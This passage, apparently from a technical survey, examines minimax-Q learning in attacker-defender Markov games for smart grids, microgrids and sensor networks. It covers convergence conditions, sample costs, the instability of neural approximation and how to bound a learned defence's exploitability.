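In this example, the two-state A/B game starts in a disturbance, with every estimate at zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The attacker hits A while the defender protects B, causing a loss of 10, and the disturbance continues. The entry for that pair of actions becomes 5, but V(D) stays at zero because the defender could avoid the loss by always protecting A. At the next stage, the attacker hits B while the defender protects A, causing a loss of 4, and that entry becomes 2. Neither fixed choice is now safe, so the linear program gives a policy that protects A with probability 5/7, with V(D) = 5 × 2/(5 + 2) = 1.43. From then on, the update for any stage that leads to a disturbance includes 0.9 times the current V(D).

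The estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the game is finite, the costs have bounded variance, γ is below 1 and play visits every combination of state and actions infinitely often. The learning rates α for each entry must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Setting α = 1/k at the kth visit to an entry meets this condition. A constant α does not, because the estimates keep responding to random outcomes. If α shrinks by a fixed percentage at each visit, learning may stop before the estimates are right.

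Learning by trying every action in every state takes many samples. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* gives an algorithm for turn-based games that needs about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each combination of state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. With γ = 0.9, stage costs between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.1 in the total, that is about 100,000 samples per combination. A turn-based game with 4,096 states and 79 actions in each would need about 32 billion. Learning therefore removes the need to know the probabilities, but the number of samples still grows with the size of the table if the method treats every entry separately.

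### False prices on a 34-node feeder

The two-way links of a smart grid also carry electricity prices to customers' meters. *Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks* (Tang, Guerrero and Zio, 2024) models an attacker who halves the price that selected meters receive and a defender who can protect some of the meters. Customers may respond to the false price by using more electricity, which can overload lines and force the operator to disconnect some of the load. Neither side knows how customers will respond, so both learn by minimax-Q. *A zero-sum Markov defender-attacker game for modeling false pricing in smart grids* (Tang, Fang and Zio, 2019) applied the same approach earlier to a simpler distribution system.

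The test grid is a standard 34-node feeder with customers at 33 of the nodes. Recording whether each of the 33 is under attack would give 8.6 billion states. Tang, Guerrero and Zio use only two states, one in which the grid meets all demand and one in which it does not. They also let the attacker attack only groups of neighbouring nodes, which reduces the number of ways to attack 16 nodes from about 1.2 billion to 18.

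The attack takes place at 17:00, when the real-time price is well below the price announced the day before. Without a defence, it leaves between 0.31% and 1.96% of demand unserved, depending on how many nodes the attacker can reach.

| Nodes attacked | Nodes protected | Unserved without defence | Unserved with defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.38% | 0.17% | 55% |
| 16 | 1 | 1.96% | 1.2% | 39% |
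| 16 | 4 | 1.96% | 0.8% | 59% |

Tang, Guerrero and Zio report that the defence cuts unserved load by 50–70%. Their figures support this in two of the three cases here, but not when one protected node faces the largest attack.

It is also doubtful that the learned policies are equilibrium policies. With 16 nodes attacked and one protected, the attacker has 18 actions and the defender 33, giving 594 combinations in each state. The published pseudocode updates one entry per trial, yet the values level off after about 100 trials, when the players can have tried less than a fifth of the combinations. The convergence proof does not resolve this doubt, because it sets α = 1, so each random outcome completely replaces the previous estimate.

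The two states also leave out the price, which matters for the next hour, so neither player's policy can take it into account. In this market, a successful attack raises demand, the operator responds with a higher price, and customers then use less. Tang, Guerrero and Zio point out that this makes a series of attacks more expensive.

### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

A neural network can estimate Q for states not visited in training, which makes it possible to try to solve a game with 50 links. But because the estimates are no longer separate table entries, an update for one state changes the estimates for others, and the contraction argument behind Shapley's theorem may then fail.

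A two-state example shows how. All costs are zero and both states lead to the second one, so the true values are zero. Suppose the "network" has a single adjustable number w and estimates the values as w and 2w. With γ = 0.9, the target for both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The least-squares fit to these two targets replaces w with 1.08w, so the estimates grow by 8% per round and are 47 times as large after 50 rounds. A table would have converged to zero. The example has no opposing players, so game theory is not the cause of the failure.

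Larger neural networks often work well in practice, but they need extra steps to keep training stable. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, train an attacker and a defender for a simulated computer network. One neural network estimates the cost table for each state. The program calculates an equilibrium of that table and trains each player's network to imitate it. It estimates the value of the next state using the average cost under the players' current policies instead of the equilibrium value, because equilibrium values fluctuate too much early in training.

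This makes learning steadier, but the update is no longer Littman's. The table also uses what both sides observe, while each player's network receives only that player's observations. If the defender cannot distinguish two situations with different equilibria, its network learns a compromise that may not be an equilibrium in either. Xie and colleagues report that the defender steadily improves against an attacker called B-line. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the defender would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

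### Opponents that do not adapt

Several recent studies handle larger systems by fixing the attacker's behaviour. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, four linked microgrids based on standard 30-bus and 118-bus systems learn together to defend themselves. Each can change the electrical properties of its lines, use its batteries, alter its exchanges with neighbours or disconnect from them. The paper calls this a Markov game, but the players are the four defenders, who share a goal. False data arrive in bursts of random length, and when no burst is under way, one starts with probability 0.45 per step.

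The defenders therefore train against attacks that are more like random disturbances than the moves of a strategic opponent. The gaps between bursts average only 1.2 steps, so the defenders also train under far more frequent attacks than most operators face. Where attacks are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, so a policy that readily disconnects a microgrid would probably be too costly.

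The microgrids also exchange updates to a shared part of their neural networks, and these updates can be falsified. To limit the damage, a central server discards the highest and lowest of the four proposed values for each parameter and averages the other two. The paper cites a convergence result that requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be compromised. The paper's test has only four microgrids, so the result doesn't apply if even one is compromised.

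*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (Mailhot, Pirani and Spinello, 2026) studies a sensor network that tracks an intruder, not a power grid. The attacker feeds a false signal into one sensor at a time. The defender sees which sensor is attacked and adds one communication link to limit how far the signal can disturb the others. The state is the attacked sensor, so a network of 100 sensors has only 100 states and fewer than 4,950 possible extra links.

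The attacker follows a set rule, usually moving to the nearby sensor where the false signal will do the most immediate damage and sometimes to a random one. This makes the defender's task a Markov decision process, which Mailhot and colleagues solve both exactly and by learning. The learned policy comes within 0.23% of the optimum for 20 sensors and 1.76% for 100. In the tracking example, both policies reduce the spread of tracking errors by about 25%.

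These figures show that the learning method works against this attacker, but not what an attacker who plans several moves ahead could do. That would be easy to find in this case. Each side sees the other's last move, so if the attacker could choose freely, the game would be turn-based and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's method could solve it.

### Testing a learned policy

Results against a particular attacker can be badly misleading. In the two-state A/B game, a defender who always protects A loses nothing to an attacker who always hits A, yet this policy has an exploitability of 11.93. A defender therefore needs to know a learned policy's exploitability, which depends on the attacker's best reply.

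Even a tester who can find the cost of the attacker's best reply to the defender's policy may still not know the value of the game. If learning has also produced an attacker's policy, the tester can fix that policy and find the defender's best reply to it. The cost of this second reply is a lower limit on the value, so the defender's exploitability is at most the difference between the two costs.

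Suppose learning in the two-state game has produced policies that ignore the future, so that each side uses its single-stage mixture in both states. Starting from the calm state, the attacker's best reply raises the expected total to 11.25, and the defender's best reply lowers it to 9.87. The tester can conclude from the difference between these totals that the defender's exploitability is at most 1.38, without solving the game; its actual value is 0.52.

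If the attacker's decision problem is too large to solve, the tester can freeze the defender's policy and train a new attacker against it. This is much better than testing against the old attacker, but it can only reveal weaknesses. If the new attacker fails, the policy may be safe or the attacker may have been poorly trained.

The comparisons in the learning studies above don't measure exploitability. Tang, Guerrero and Zio compare results with and without a defence, Xie and colleagues report results against B-line, and Mailhot and colleagues measure the distance from the best reply to one fixed rule. Shakarian and colleagues came closer by having an attacker search for a reply to their simple defence, but the search gave only a lower limit on exploitability, and their game had a single stage. Lakshminarayana and colleagues' algorithm gives an upper limit on the distance from equilibrium,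 but also for a single-stage game. For Markov games small enough for value iteration, as in Guo and colleagues' work, the error bound on the values also limits the exploitability of the computed policy.

### A bound for 50 links

For some large games, a tester can find such limits without listing the states. One example has 50 identical links with the probabilities used before (μ = 0.8, λ = 0.5, f = 0.01 and r = 0.2). Each side acts on one link per stage, each link that is down at the end of a stage counts as a loss of 1, and γ = 0.9. In this example, the defender protects or repairs a link chosen at random, whatever its condition.

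The attacker does best to hit a working link, since this adds 0.784 to the expected number of failures, compared with 0.166 for a link that is already down. If D links are down now, the expected number at the end of the stage is then 1.284 + 0.782D. Try a total cost of the form w₀ + wD. It has to satisfy

w₀ + wD = (1 + 0.9w)(1.284 + 0.782D) + 0.9w₀

for every D, which gives w = 2.64 and w₀ = 43.4. An attacker who starts with all 50 links working can therefore force a total of about 43.4 against this policy.

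A defender who repairs a failed link whenever there is one, and otherwise protects a link at random, does much better. The same kind of calculation, with a small correction for stages when no link has failed, shows that no attacker can force more than 33.2 against this policy. An attacker who picks one of the 50 links at random in each stage can force at least 29.9 against any defence. The repair-first policy therefore has an exploitability of at most 3.3, compared with between about 10 and 13.5 for the random policy.

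The calculation covers 10¹⁵ states in a few lines because the costs of the failed links add up and the links fail independently once both sides have acted. If the links were not identical, each would need its own weight in place of w, for a total of only 50 numbers. If one link backs up another, or a storm can take down several at once, a sum of separate weights no longer describes the cost exactly. The sum can still give a valid upper limit if the tester checks that no attack in any state can push the expected cost above it. However, the limit may be loose, and the check becomes harder as the links depend more on one another.
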